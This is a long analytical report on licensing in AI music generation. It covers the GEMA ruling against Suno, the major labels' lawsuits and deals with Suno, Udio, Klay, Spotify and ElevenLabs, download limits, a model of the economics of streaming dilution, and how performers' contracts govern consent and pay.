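GEMA had given Suno prompts containing a song's title, lyrics and musical style, and the outputs recognisably reproduced the originals. The court concluded that the model had memorised the songs and that the copy stored on German servers therefore contained unlawful reproductions. It held Suno, not the person typing the prompts, responsible for the outputs. GEMA had repeated its prompts between 4 and 176 times and recorded the closest matches. The test shows that Suno's model could reproduce these songs, but not how often it did so for ordinary users.

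Suno relied on a European exception that allows copying for text and data mining. The court rejected this defence, in part because Suno had bypassed YouTube's cipher to get the music. It also applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that all four fair use factors favoured the composers. It ordered Suno to stop training on the six songs, even in the United States, and to pay damages, which the court has not yet set.

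The ruling is less useful to Universal and Sony than it appears. GEMA sued over compositions, while the labels are suing over recordings. The court's finding on market harm relied on outputs substantially similar to the originals, but the labels do not claim that the outputs infringe, and they need a judge to accept market dilution as harm. An American judge is also free to ignore a German court's reading of US law.

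Suno said that the ruling misunderstood its technology and US law, and that it was considering an appeal (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*). The judgment was not yet final in mid-August. By then Suno had announced a licensing deal with BMG, although the two companies had probably begun negotiating before the court ruled.

### The dispute over v6

Suno could reduce its future risk by replacing its old models with one trained on licensed music, which is roughly how it presents v6. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* quotes Suno's Jack Brody as saying the training data "doesn't include data from" Universal or Sony.

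Universal and Sony argue that Suno still indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music by relying on its earlier models (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). A developer can train a new model on songs that an older one generated, or use people's reactions to those songs to teach the new model what listeners like. Either method could pass on much of what the old model learned without anyone copying the original recordings again. Suno has not disclosed enough to show how much v6 depends on such methods.

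The labels' legal position is difficult because if a generated song doesn't infringe the recordings behind it, training on that song doesn't obviously infringe them either. The labels may do better by arguing that any court order should cover v6 because it is a product of the original copying. In its answer to the second suit, Suno again relies on fair use and denies acting unlawfully (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026).

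V6 could also affect the argument about dilution. If Suno can make equally popular music without Universal's or Sony's recordings, much of the competition would have arrived anyway, and the labels will find it harder to blame their losses on the copying. Their case becomes stronger if v6 is good only because it inherited what the earlier models learned.

### Why both sides have reason to settle

Suno could find a settlement attractive even if it expected to win. If it thought it had a one in three chance of paying $30,000 for each recording in the second suit, its expected loss would be about $600 million, more than it raised in June. At $3,000 per recording, the expected loss would be about $60 million. The size of any award therefore matters at least as much as the odds of losing. The labels are also seeking an injunction, which could be worse for Suno than damages if it forced the company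 to withdraw its models.

Other claimants add to the pressure on Suno. *UMG Recordings v. Suno*, published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists nine music cases against the company in US courts, including two from the labels. Settling with Universal and Sony would remove the largest known claims but leave several others.

The labels' risk is harder to quantify. If the courts decide that training on recordings is fair use, AI companies will no longer face the threat of enormous damages and will lose their main reason to buy training licences. Other developers could rely on the same ruling. Labels could still sell things that fair use doesn't cover, such as permission to use an artist's voice or name, but that business would be smaller and depend more on artists' consent. Settling before a ruling avoids this risk and lets both sides keep claiming that they would have won.

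This helps explain why the two sides have fought over how many recordings belong in the case. Suno's lawyers called the attempt to add 61,026 recordings "a too-familiar page from the standard playbook" of large music companies, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Saylor refused to add them to avoid delaying a decision on fair use, which he called the "predominant issue" in the case. The labels restored most of the pressure on Suno by filing the second suit.

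On 30 October 2026 Suno asked Saylor to pause that suit until he rules on fair use in the first. If he agrees, he will decide the main legal question in a case worth at most $84 million in copyright damages, though the labels could still pursue the larger claim if Suno loses. The same day, Saylor set 22 June 2027 as the deadline for dispositive motions, which ask him to decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Initial expert reports are due on 28 January and should show more clearly how much evidence of dilution the labels have.

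Sony's cases against Udio could produce a different answer, because appeals from New York and Boston go to different courts. A neutral statistician is helping the two companies choose the sample of prompts and output that Udio must hand over in the first case. A representative sample could show how often people ask for music close to an existing artist's, which would be better evidence of substitution than songs generated from prompts by the labels' lawyers. The judge has postponed all conferences in the case without setting new dates.

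A ruling on fair use in the Suno case is unlikely before the second half of 2027, at least three years after the labels sued, and the losing side will probably appeal. Suno has kept operating in the meantime, and its valuation has risen more than tenfold since 2024. The delay has therefore increased what the labels might collect, but it has also given AI-generated music more time to find an audience.

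## What the licences allow AI companies and their users to do

While the courts work towards a ruling on fair use, Universal and Warner have been signing contracts that set out what AI companies may do with their music. The limits on users differ a good deal between services. Users of the app that Udio is building will have to pick a participating artist and song, and they won't be able to take what they make off the app. Suno blocks requests for a known artist, but its paying subscribers can put their songs on Spotify.

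The companies have not published their contracts. The terms in the table come from press releases, interviews and terms of service, except those marked "reported", which come from a private webinar about Udio's app. The Suno row describes v6, and the other rows mostly describe services still in development when the companies announced them.

| Licence | Music for training | Artists and songs users can choose | Owner of the result | Can it leave the service? | What triggers payment |
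|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal–Udio, October 2025 | Authorised and licensed music | Those taking part | The artist's rights holder (reported) | No | Each creation (reported) |
| Warner–Udio, November 2025 | Authorised and licensed music | Those taking part | The artist's rights holder (reported) | No | Each creation (reported) |
| Warner–Suno, November 2025 | Music selected by Warner, among other sources | None yet | The paying subscriber | Yes, within limits | Share of Suno's revenue; formula undisclosed |
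| Universal, Sony and Warner–Klay | Licensed music | Those taking part | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Universal–Spotify, May 2026 | Undisclosed | Those taking part | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Revenue share; trigger undisclosed |
| Universal–ElevenLabs, September 2026 | Licensed music | Those taking part | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### From training to payment

A licence has to specify what the AI company may train on. When Universal Music Group settled with Udio, it promised that the new service would use a model trained on "authorized and licensed music" (Universal Music Group, 2025). Universal's and Warner's deals with Udio both cover recordings and compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform* (2025).

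Labels seem to decide for their artists which recordings AI companies can train on. Suno's Jack Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Warner had "basically figured out which music to hand over". Warner has promised that artists will decide whether Suno uses their names, likenesses and voices in new songs, and that songwriters will decide the same for their compositions. But the trade publication Complete Music Update concluded that Warner would not seek individual consent for anything else. If so, Warner could let Suno train on a singer's records even if she refused to let it use her voice.

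Using a particular singer's voice or name needs separate permission. The licensed services plan to offer it only for artists who take part.

These permissions also differ in what they let users make. Universal's recent agreements focus on existing music. Universal Music Group (2026) announced that ElevenLabs, a developer of AI voices and audio, would build a platform for remixes, mashups and new interpretations of participating artists' tracks. It also promised "personalized vocal experiences" but did not explain what these would be. Warner's agreement with Udio explicitly covers new songs in the voices of artists who consent.

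ElevenLabs already sells ElevenMusic, an app that generates original songs, like Suno. ElevenLabs (2026) says the Universal platform will be separate, but neither company has disclosed whether ElevenLabs may also train ElevenMusic on Universal's recordings. If it may, the licence supports a general music generator as well as a remix service.

AI companies can pay for each use of a song or share part of their revenue. Udio plans to pay royalties each time a user presses "create", and it will know whom to pay because the user will have chosen an artist and a song. Suno has shared part of its revenue with its partners since v6 launched, and each partner decides how to divide the money. V6 users don't choose a licensed song, so Suno has no comparable record of whose music they used.

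A recording may help to train Udio's model and still earn nothing from "create" payments if no user ever picks it. Tracing each recording's influence on a generated song would fill that gap, but nobody seems close to doing it. Hu reports in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* that Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, told members of Kobalt, an independent music publisher, that such tracing was fundamentally difficult and perhaps impossible with current models.

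In September 2026 Spotify was still building a tool that, according to Spotify and Universal, would let Premium subscribers pay extra to make AI covers and remixes. The American Bazaar reported that participating artists would get a share of the revenue, and Music Business Worldwide reported that all Spotify users would be able to play the results. The companies have not disclosed whether those plays will draw on the ordinary royalty pool. If they do, AI-generated covers will reduce other recordings' share of royalties even if the covers never leave Spotify.

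The Klay licences are the only ones here that all three majors have signed. The start-up says it trained its model entirely on licensed music, and it plans a subscription service where listeners can rework existing songs. Universal Music Group was the first to make an agreement with Klay, as it noted when it settled with Udio.

### Udio's planned app, Starstruck

Udio's new phone app, Starstruck, is meant for ordinary fans, not professional musicians. Sanchez demonstrated it to Kobalt's members in a webinar on 30 April 2026, and Cherie Hu, founder of the research firm Water & Music, obtained a recording. Udio planned to launch the app in 2026 but had apparently not done so by early December.

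Starstruck has four modes. Cover keeps a song's lyrics and melody and generates a new performance in another artist's style. Hu's hypothetical example is a Taylor Swift song in the style of Charli XCX. Reimagine keeps the lyrics but sets them to new music. Remix changes the genre of an existing recording, for instance from country to reggae. In Create, users write lyrics and have a chosen artist's voice sing them, within limits on topic, language and style.

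The modes rely on different rights. Remix starts from an existing recording, so it needs permission from both the label that owns the recording and the song's publisher. Reimagine uses only part of the composition. Cover needs rights to the composition and permission to use the identity of the second performer, who may have no connection with the song. Human musicians don't need that second permission for an ordinary cover, because they sing in their own voices.

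Users will not own the recordings they generate. Sanchez said each recording would belong to whoever holds the participating artist's rights, which could be a label, a publisher or the artist. He does not seem to have explained who would own a Cover that involves two artists with different rights holders.

Fans will pay for one of two subscriptions, Standard or Pro, each with a monthly limit on creations. Sanchez suggested that the more expensive plan could give fans earlier access to new releases for remixing. It is unclear whether a finished track will earn royalties each time its maker replays it, or only once, when the maker presses "create".

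Kobalt's chief digital officer, Bob Bruderman, said at the webinar that songwriters would earn "significantly more" than they do from ordinary streaming, but gave no figures. He was describing Kobalt's deal. Universal and Warner own recordings as well as songs and may have agreed to a different split.

To keep Starstruck's songs inside the app, Udio plans to encrypt its streams, which makes the files harder to copy but can't stop someone from recording the sound as it plays. It will therefore also add an inaudible watermark that identifies each track as Udio's, and keep a fingerprint of the track, a compact description of the audio that software can compare with other files. If someone uploads a Starstruck song to Spotify, the distributor or Spotify could find the match and block it, but only if they agree to check.

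Udio's older website has restricted users in the same way for over a year. On the day of the Universal settlement, Sanchez told users in *A New Era of Music* that downloads would stop immediately, and offered subscribers extra credits. Many users were furious because they could no longer upload their tracks to streaming services or use them in their own projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025).

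### Suno's v6

Suno's v6, released worldwide on 9 September 2026, is the main product of these licences that people can already use. Subscribers get v6 and v6-wild, which produces less predictable results, while everyone gets the faster v6-mini.

Brody said Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data from its predecessors. At launch, the licensed music in that data seems to have been mostly Warner's. Suno had only begun to add music from BMG, and Believe, a French company that distributes independent artists, had announced its own deal the day before. Suno will include Believe and TuneCore music only from artists and labels that take part.

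Suno also used data from its users. It generates two versions of a song for each request and records which one the user prefers, so that it can train later models on those preferences. The company told Music Business Worldwide that by user data it meant these preferences, not audio people had uploaded. However, its terms of service also let it train on whatever users submit, and grant it a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use the generated songs to improve its models.

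*Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes how users can take the vocals from one of their songs and the drums from another, or isolate a guitar riff and build a beat around it. None of this requires a famous voice, and v6 offers no way to request a Warner artist's identity, so the artists' right to refuse such use has little practical effect on v6.

Artist-based products are supposed to come next, in what Brody calls "phase two" of the partnerships, according to Axios. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) reported that the launch date, price and artists' pay for the planned remixes were still undecided. Brody has said ownership will work differently for these remixes because they start from someone else's music. This part of Suno could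 end up quite similar to Starstruck.

Suno retired all its earlier, unlicensed models when v6 arrived, as its deal with Warner required, but it did not withdraw the songs they had made. According to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, users can still play and share those songs, and can rework them with v6. Subscribers can also download them and release them commercially.

Brody says a paying subscriber owns a new v6 song as an "original creation", but Suno's legal terms only transfer whatever rights the company has in the song, without promising that any copyright exists. In the United States, copyright protects only human authorship, so someone who typed a short prompt may be free to sell the song but unable to stop others from copying it.

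### How much the download limits restrict

Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) limited how many songs subscribers could download from 3 September. Before then, they could download as many as they liked. The table compares these limits with the number of songs each plan could generate when Suno announced the change, at five credits per song.

| Plan | Price per month | Songs it can generate | Songs it can download | Commercial use |
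|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10 a day | 7 in total | No |
| Pro | $8–10 | 500 a month | 20 a month | Yes |
| Premier | $24–30 | 2,000 a month | 60 a month, or unlimited from Suno Studio | Yes |

Warner's original announcement had ruled out free downloads. Suno has since moved closer to that. It now offers the seven trial downloads only to accounts that existed before 3 September and gives newer accounts only occasional trials, according to *Suno Download Limits*, a page by the rival music generator Mubert that cites Suno's help centre.

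Suno subscribers can generate and play as many songs as their credits allow, but they must use a download on a song before they can release, sell or license it. One download covers every file format and the song's separate vocal and instrumental parts, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Users can also remix one another's songs if the maker allows it. They can't use those remixes commercially on any plan, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*.

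Suno says the limits will make mass exports harder. They raise the minimum price a Premier subscriber pays per downloaded song from 1.2 cents to 40 cents. That is twice the minimum price Michael Smith agreed with his supplier for the songs in his streaming fraud. At half a cent per stream, a song must be played 80 times to earn back the 40 cents.

This should discourage people who upload thousands of songs in the hope that a few find listeners. It should deter organised fraudsters less, because a track that reaches Spotify's 1,000-stream threshold has earned about $5, which makes 40 cents a small expense. Subscribers may also be able to avoid the limits by using Suno Studio, the company's editing software. If Premier subscribers can open and export finished songs there, they can still download thousands at the old price.

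The limits barely restrict how much music leaves Suno. If each of its roughly 2 million paying subscribers downloaded 20 songs a month, they would export about 1.3 million a day, roughly 14 times as many AI-generated tracks as Deezer receives from all sources. Most subscribers presumably want far fewer than 20, but that was also true before the limits.

Suno's terms forbid users from getting around the limits by recording or stream-ripping songs. They also let Suno mark each file with the user's plan and whether the download was permitted. European rules have required such services to put machine-readable marks in generated audio since 2 December 2026, so Suno would have needed some form of marking anyway.

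### Why Universal wants closed platforms and Warner accepts downloads

A closed platform limits how generated music can compete with other recordings. A Starstruck song can't collect royalties from Spotify's pool or replace a hired band in an advertisement, but it can still take up listening time that would have gone to ordinary recordings. A Suno song can compete in all three ways because it can be downloaded.

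Universal has made a closed platform a condition of settling with AI companies. Its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, publicly linked the continuing lawsuit against Suno to Suno's lack of interest in building one, according to Hu. Closed platforms also let rights holders see what people make with their music and charge for it. At an industry event in May, Sanchez said that most artists and rights holders need a highly controlled service before they will feel comfortable with the technology, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*.

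Warner licensed Udio's closed platform, but it also licensed Suno, which people were already using in large numbers. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, explained the Suno deal by pointing to Suno's rapid growth in users and revenue, Music Business Worldwide reported. He also said that licences should reflect the value of music "on and off platform". Suno now warns in its terms that rights holders may be entitled to collect money when songs made with its service earn revenue elsewhere. Neither Suno nor Warner has explained how this would work, but it could give Warner income from songs that compete with its own.

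Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens", which fits how some musicians use the service. Gatie, for example, would struggle to finish his demos with his producers if he couldn't take the files out of Suno. The exemption for Suno Studio serves the same customers.

Play counts on Udio and Suno suggest that a platform loses listeners when users can't take songs off it. Hu found that the most popular tracks on Udio's website get around 100 plays a month, while Suno's regularly pass 200,000 on Suno alone. Udio's lack of downloads probably explains only part of the gap, since Suno is much larger and Udio has turned its attention to Starstruck. But fans usually make remixes to share, and Udio has to persuade them to pay for songs they can't post on TikTok.

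Spotify may have a better chance of making a closed service popular, because its users already have friends and playlists there. It has more than 290 million paying subscribers. But preventing users from taking AI-generated tracks off Spotify matters less to performers, because their own recordings are on the same service.

The right to download a song also doesn't guarantee that anyone will distribute it. In April 2026, according to Axios, Believe blocked the distribution of music made with Suno, five months before it licensed its own artists' music to the company. A few large distributors could restrict the spread of generated songs more than Suno's download limits do.

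### What Sony has licensed

Sony has licensed Klay but neither Suno nor Udio. According to The American Bazaar, Sony, Universal and Warner have worked with Spotify since 2025 on AI products that Spotify says will put artists first. That commitment is broader than a licence for the remix tool, and by early September Spotify had announced licences for the tool with Universal and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, but not with Sony.

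Sony's lawsuits against Udio concern the recordings that Udio copied to train its earlier models. Udio had disabled downloads long before Sony sued it for the second time in July 2026, so songs leaving the service can't be Sony's only objection. Disabling downloads also doesn't compensate Sony for the earlier copying. Universal's settlement included compensation for past copying as well as the new licences. Sony may be holding out for a better price, or it may expect a stronger position after a ruling on fair use.

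Sony's licence to Klay suggests that the label is willing to sell training rights to a company that asks first. Klay says it trained on no unlicensed recordings, so the two companies had no earlier copying to dispute.

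## What a label gains and risks by licensing

The major labels are negotiating with AI companies from a fairly comfortable position. Worldwide recorded-music revenue rose 6.4 percent in 2025, or about $1.9 billion, to $31.7 billion, according to IFPI, the labels' international trade body. Most of the AI licences did not yet exist that year. A label therefore has to weigh what a licence would add against what the licensed product might take from a business that is already growing.

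### What the labels have disclosed

Labels can gain from licensing in several ways, and their executives discuss most of them with investors. They rarely give amounts.

Settlement money is the simplest gain. Universal received compensation from Udio but did not disclose the amount. Warner reported a $12 million "digital revenue settlement" for the last three months of 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG generated $1.84bn in calendar Q4*. Warner settled with both Udio and Suno in that quarter, but the $12 million could equally have come from a streaming service that had underpaid. Even if it all came from AI companies, it was less than 1 percent of the quarter's revenue. Universal's profits for the first half of 2025 also included a large settlement, but the Udio deal came months later. *Revenue Up 5.3% in First Half of 2026* (2026) lists unusually high legal fees among the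 reasons for Universal's lower net profit a year later, but does not give a separate figure for the AI cases.

A label would also like a guaranteed fee. *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026* (Boles, 2026) reports that Warner's contracts with streaming services often guarantee a minimum payment per subscriber, and that the company credits these terms with much of its recent growth in subscription income. The labels have announced no comparable guarantee from an AI company. Armin Zerza, then Warner's chief financial officer, told investors in February 2026 that Suno's payments would be "variable" and depend on consumption, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno’s revenue opportunity, $1.65bn M&A spending power, and TikTok*. Warner therefore earns more when people use Suno more, which gives it a reason to want Suno to grow.

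Warner expects its AI licences to "contribute materially" to growth in subscription streaming revenue in the financial year that began on 1 October 2026, but has not said by how much, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue* (2026). Warner's Robert Kyncl had said in February that TikTok brought in a low single-digit percentage of Warner's revenue and was not material to the company. One percent of Warner's $7.437 billion revenue is $74 million, about a quarter of what Suno was earning a year at the time. Suno is unlikely to pay that much to one of its several partners.

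But Kyncl may have used "materially" in a narrower sense. Warner's subscription streaming revenue rose by about $390 million in the year to September 2026, to $3.017 billion. An extra $30 million would add one percentage point to its growth, and Suno could plausibly pay that. Warner's latest annual results include very little money from v6 because it launched only three weeks before the year ended, so the first real evidence should come in early 2027.

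Labels also hope that fans will spend more. Kyncl predicted in February that streaming services' future "superfan" subscriptions, which will cost more and offer extra features, would all include AI tools for making music. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said in October 2025 that its AI partnerships would create "new and significant sources of future revenue", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has a new YouTube deal that includes guardrails around AI*. If, for example, 5 percent of Spotify's 290 million subscribers paid an extra $3 a month for AI remixes, they would spend about $520 million a year. If two thirds of that went to rights holders, including songwriters, they would receive about $350 million, or about 1 percent of today's recorded-music revenue.

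Shares in an AI company could be worth more to a label than fees if the company does well. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the majors were asking Suno and Udio for small stakes as well as licence fees. It is unclear whether any label got one. The investors named in Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026) do not include a record company. A 1 percent stake in Suno would have been worth about $25 million in November 2025 and up to $54 million seven months later, before allowing for the new shares Suno issued.

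Finally, a licence gives a label some influence over the product. Warner got Suno to retire its unlicensed models, and Universal got Udio to stop downloads. Warner is also protecting itself through its contracts with streaming services. In August, Kyncl said that more of these contracts now require the service to identify fully AI-generated tracks and remove them from the pro-rata calculation. Warner is trying to ensure that such songs earn nothing from streaming, even though Suno, its licensee, charges subscribers partly for the right to release their songs commercially.

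### Suno's finances

The potential income from licensing depends heavily on Suno, by far the largest AI music company that a major has licensed. Suno's annual revenue was $300 million as of February 2026, up from about $200 million when it signed with Warner. That equals about 1 percent of recorded-music revenue, but the comparison overstates Suno's relative size, because its figure is what customers pay, while the industry's is mostly what labels receive after streaming services take their cut.

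Suno's roughly 2 million subscribers pay an average of about $12.50 a month. This is similar to the price of an ordinary streaming subscription in the United States and supports Zerza's argument that people will pay more for music they can interact with. But only about 2% of the 100 million people who have tried Suno pay for it.

Suno's June 2026 funding round, led by the investment firm Bond Capital, raised more than $400 million and valued the company at $5.4 billion, or 18 times its February revenue. That price makes sense only if investors expect Suno to become several times larger. In *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter*, Lazarus (2026) reports that one of them, Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, argues that Suno's real business is people making music just for themselves, not producing hits. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, gives birthday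 songs and tributes to hospice patients as examples, but doubts whether such uses can sustain a business that size.

If Martin is right, licensing Suno is a better deal for the labels than it looks. Somebody who makes a birthday song for their sister probably wasn't going to stream a Warner recording instead, and the song will not compete for royalties on Spotify. But such customers may not care whether Suno trained on famous recordings, which would give the labels less bargaining power.

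### When a licence pays

A simple model helps to compare the fee with the harm. Leaving aside any legal claims it gives up, a label gains from a licence if

F > m × Δa × R

where F is the annual licence fee, m is the label's share of streams, Δa is the extra share of streams that AI-generated tracks gain because of the licence, and R is the annual royalty pool. The right-hand side is what the label loses to dilution. The model assumes that the pool stays the same size, that AI-generated tracks earn the usual rate per stream, and that every label loses in proportion to its streams.

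Suppose the pool is $10 billion a year and a label has 16 percent of streams. If its licence raises the AI-generated share of streams by one percentage point, $100 million moves from other recordings to AI-generated tracks, and the label loses $16 million of it. A fee of $25 million would leave the label $9 million better off. The fee would no longer cover the loss if the AI-generated share rose by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

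Δa is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on what would have happened without the licence. Suno had $200 million in revenue before any major licensed it, so much of its growth might have happened anyway. If so, Δa is small and even a modest fee is worth taking. For Udio, Δa is probably negative, because the settlement stopped its users from downloading songs. Universal would then have gained from that licence even without a fee. A licence could also increase Δa by making Suno more attractive to investors and distributors, but Suno's later fundraising doesn't show how much the Warner deal contributed.

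Warner's accounts allow a rough estimate. Warner earned $3.98 billion from subscription and advertising-funded streaming of recorded music in the year to September, which can stand in for m × R. Genuine plays of AI-generated tracks seem to make up at most about 0.45 percent of Deezer's streams. If that share held everywhere, and Warner's licence caused all of those plays, Warner would lose about $18 million a year. It could recover that with 6 percent of Suno's February revenue.

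This is a crude estimate, since not all streaming money comes from pro-rata pools and other services may have more AI listening than Deezer. Still, it suggests the licence is probably profitable for Warner now. The risk is that AI-generated tracks become much more popular. If they took 10 percent of streams, Warner would lose about $400 million a year, more than Suno's revenue in February.

### Why other people bear most of the dilution

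The label in the example collects the whole $25 million fee but bears only 16 percent of the dilution. The table adds a larger label with 33 percent of the recorded-music market, which was Universal's share in 2025 according to Quartr's *Universal Music Group (UMG) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The table also shows what happens if AI-generated tracks mainly replace background music, assuming the licensing label owns 4 percent of that music and the larger label owns 10 percent. All the numbers except Universal's share are invented.

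| | Share of streams | Licence fee | Result if losses fall evenly | Result if AI tracks replace background music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label that licenses | 16% | $25 million | +$9 million | +$21 million |
| Larger label without a licence | 33% | $0 | −$33 million | −$10 million |
| Everyone else | 51% | $0 | −$51 million | −$86 million |

In both cases rights holders as a whole lose $75 million, but the label that licenses comes out ahead. That label need not be acting in bad faith, since it has little commercial reason to count losses that fall on its rivals or on independent musicians. Independent musicians have fewer ways to get paid for the use of their work. Reuters reported in June that more than 1,800 independent artists were supporting class actions against Suno and Udio.

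The larger label would need more than $33 million to accept the same licence. This may help explain why Warner, the smallest major, signed with Suno first, while Universal has held out. But a label with a larger catalogue can presumably charge more, and if fees rose in proportion to market share, a label's size would not affect its incentive to sign.

When one label licenses, other labels have more reason to do the same. Once Warner had licensed Suno, Universal could do less to limit Suno's growth by refusing. Universal would suffer some dilution either way, so a fee became more attractive. But Universal still has legal claims that in theory are worth billions of dollars, and it would give up at least some of them in a settlement.

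Performers can lose even when their label gains. Suppose the licensing label pays its featured artists 20 percent of what their recordings earn. Dilution cuts those earnings by $16 million, so the artists lose $3.2 million. To leave them no worse off as a group, the label has to pass on about 13 percent of its $25 million fee. If it passed on nothing, it would profit from any fee above $12.8 million, because the artists would bear the rest of the loss. At a fee of $14 million, for example, the label would gain $1.2 million while the label and its artists together lost $2 million.

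The outcome for an individual performer also depends on how the label divides the money, which contracts partly determine. If the label shares the fee according to streams, its biggest stars will get most of it, even if its pianists are the ones losing listeners. The model also leaves out any bookings that session musicians lose to the licensed tool, because those losses aren't a cost to the label.

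### The precedent of Napster, YouTube and Spotify

The majors faced a similar situation in December 1999, when they sued Napster, a service that let people copy music files from one another's computers. They won, and Napster shut down in July 2001, but its users moved to other file-sharing services. Worldwide recorded-music revenue fell by roughly 40 percent between the start of the century and 2014, and lawsuits did little to stop the decline. Revenue recovered only when paid streaming became popular.

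The labels' approach to YouTube was closer to what Warner has done with Suno. Universal publicly threatened to sue the site in September 2006. The following month, Google agreed to buy YouTube for $1.65 billion, and *The New York Times* reported that Universal, Warner and Sony BMG had taken small stakes in it, together worth up to about $50 million, as part of licensing deals. Labels also took shares in Spotify at a nominal price in its early years and charged it for their music. Warner sold its Spotify shares for $504 million in 2018. Universal kept its stake much longer and announced a partial sale in 2026, according to Stock Analysis' *Universal Music Group Earnings Call Transcripts*.

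These stakes were profitable, but the licences have been worth far more. Boles estimates that Spotify accounted for about $1.56 billion of Warner's revenue in the year to September 2026, so Warner gets as much from Spotify every four months as it did from selling all its Spotify shares. YouTube contributed about $1.04 billion in the same year. If AI licensing followed this pattern, the labels would be right to care more about ongoing licence payments than about equity.

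Warner may have much less leverage over Suno at renewal than it has over Spotify. Spotify has to renew its licences to keep offering the recordings its customers want to hear, while Suno needs recordings mainly to train its models. Warner's digital agreements generally last one to three years, and neither Warner nor Suno has explained whether Suno could keep using its v6 model after their licence ended. If it could, it would have less need to renew. Services like Starstruck, where users choose a particular artist, would depend on labels for longer.

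Spotify also didn't make recordings that competed with the labels' own. Kyncl prefers a comparison with the 1950s, when film studios feared that television would replace cinema, until Walt Disney made a production deal with the broadcaster ABC and studios discovered a huge new source of income. But the studios earned that income by making programmes, whereas a label that licenses Suno supplies training data to a company whose customers make the songs themselves.

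### Why the labels changed course

Defence against unlicensed rivals is a large part of why the labels license generative AI. They learned from Napster that winning in court may not bring customers back, and by late 2025 Suno had become popular without their permission. A licence at least gave them some influence over what happened next. This explanation fits Universal particularly well, since it has insisted on closed platforms, but it fits Warner less well, because a label concerned mainly with defence would probably not have agreed to let paying users download the songs they make.

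Growth is a better explanation for Warner's deal with Suno, which pays Warner more as Suno's audience grows. But growth from AI is still a forecast. Universal's revenue rose 5.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, excluding acquisitions and currency changes. *Universal Music wächst im dritten Quartal zweistellig* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that the company credited streaming, physical sales and publishing. *Warner Music revenue hits record as annual adjusted earnings rise 22%* (Proactive, 2026) attributes Warner's record year to subscription streaming and cost savings.

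The evidence that labels are adopting AI to cut costs is weak. Warner's restructuring plan should save $300 million a year by its 2027 financial year, according to Quartr's *Warner Music Group (WMG) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Kyncl has also said that the company uses AI in finance, legal work, marketing and human resources. However, Warner announced the plan in July 2025, months before it licensed Suno or Udio, and has not said how much of the saving comes from AI. Replacing office work with software is also a separate decision from licensing recordings to Suno, and that licensing doesn't make Warner's own records cheaper to produce.

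The labels may also have wanted to reassure investors that AI would not ruin their business. The timing fits this explanation, since Universal announced its Udio settlement the evening before an investor call, and Warner announced its own the day before its annual results. But companies often save good news for such occasions, and the AI deals have not obviously helped Universal's share price. In March 2026, a day after the company reported revenue growth of nearly 9 percent for 2025, its shares fell to what was then an all-time low of €17.83 (Complete Music Update, 2026). They later fell further. A rise of about 15 percent on 30 October, after the third-quarter results, brought them to only €18.19, which implies a price of about €15.80 the day before. The wish to reassure investors may explain when the labels announced their deals and how enthusiastically they described them, but it doesn't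 explain why Universal turned down Suno, the AI music company that investors value most highly.

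## What performers' contracts say about consent and pay

Performers' contracts with their label largely determine how much of a licence fee they receive and whether the label had to ask them before licensing their recordings. Most performers seem to have no right to refuse the use of their recordings to train AI. Singers have more control over AI copies of their voices. Session musicians are in court over whether the labels owe them anything.

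### What ownership of a recording allows

A traditional recording contract gives the label the copyright in everything the artist records for it. The label can therefore let AI companies copy those recordings even if the contract doesn't mention AI. It needs the artist's approval only if the contract requires it.

Labels have also long written contracts to cover technologies that do not yet exist. In 1963 the Ronettes, the group that sang "Be My Baby", gave Phil Spector's company, Philles Records, the right to reproduce their performances "by any method now or hereafter known". The contract did not mention films or television, but Spector later licensed the recordings for both, including for *Dirty Dancing*, and the group sued. New York's highest court ruled in 2002 that Philles owned the recordings outright and could use them in any way the contract did not forbid. The Ronettes could still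 claim royalties on record sales, but not a share of the film and television money, because the contract had not promised them one.

This is probably the best guide to how a New York court would treat a training licence under an old contract. The label could grant the licence, and the artist might struggle to show that any royalty clause covered the income. But no court seems to have decided the point for AI.

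A narrower grant of rights can produce a different result. In 2001 a federal judge in New York refused to stop a start-up from selling e-books of novels by Kurt Vonnegut and others, because the authors had probably given their publisher, Random House, only the right to sell their work "in book form". Musicians who license their recordings to a label for a number of years, as more now do, are closer to those novelists than to the Ronettes, because they keep any rights they do not grant.

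Recent contracts deal with AI more directly than older ones. Artists' lawyers now ask for clauses that forbid training or voice cloning without consent, and labels ask for clauses that permit them. Recording contracts are private, so nobody outside the industry knows how often each side succeeds. A new clause does little for older recordings, which make up most of a major label's catalogue, unless the artist has enough leverage to renegotiate the earlier deal.

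### Approval clauses and rights in a voice

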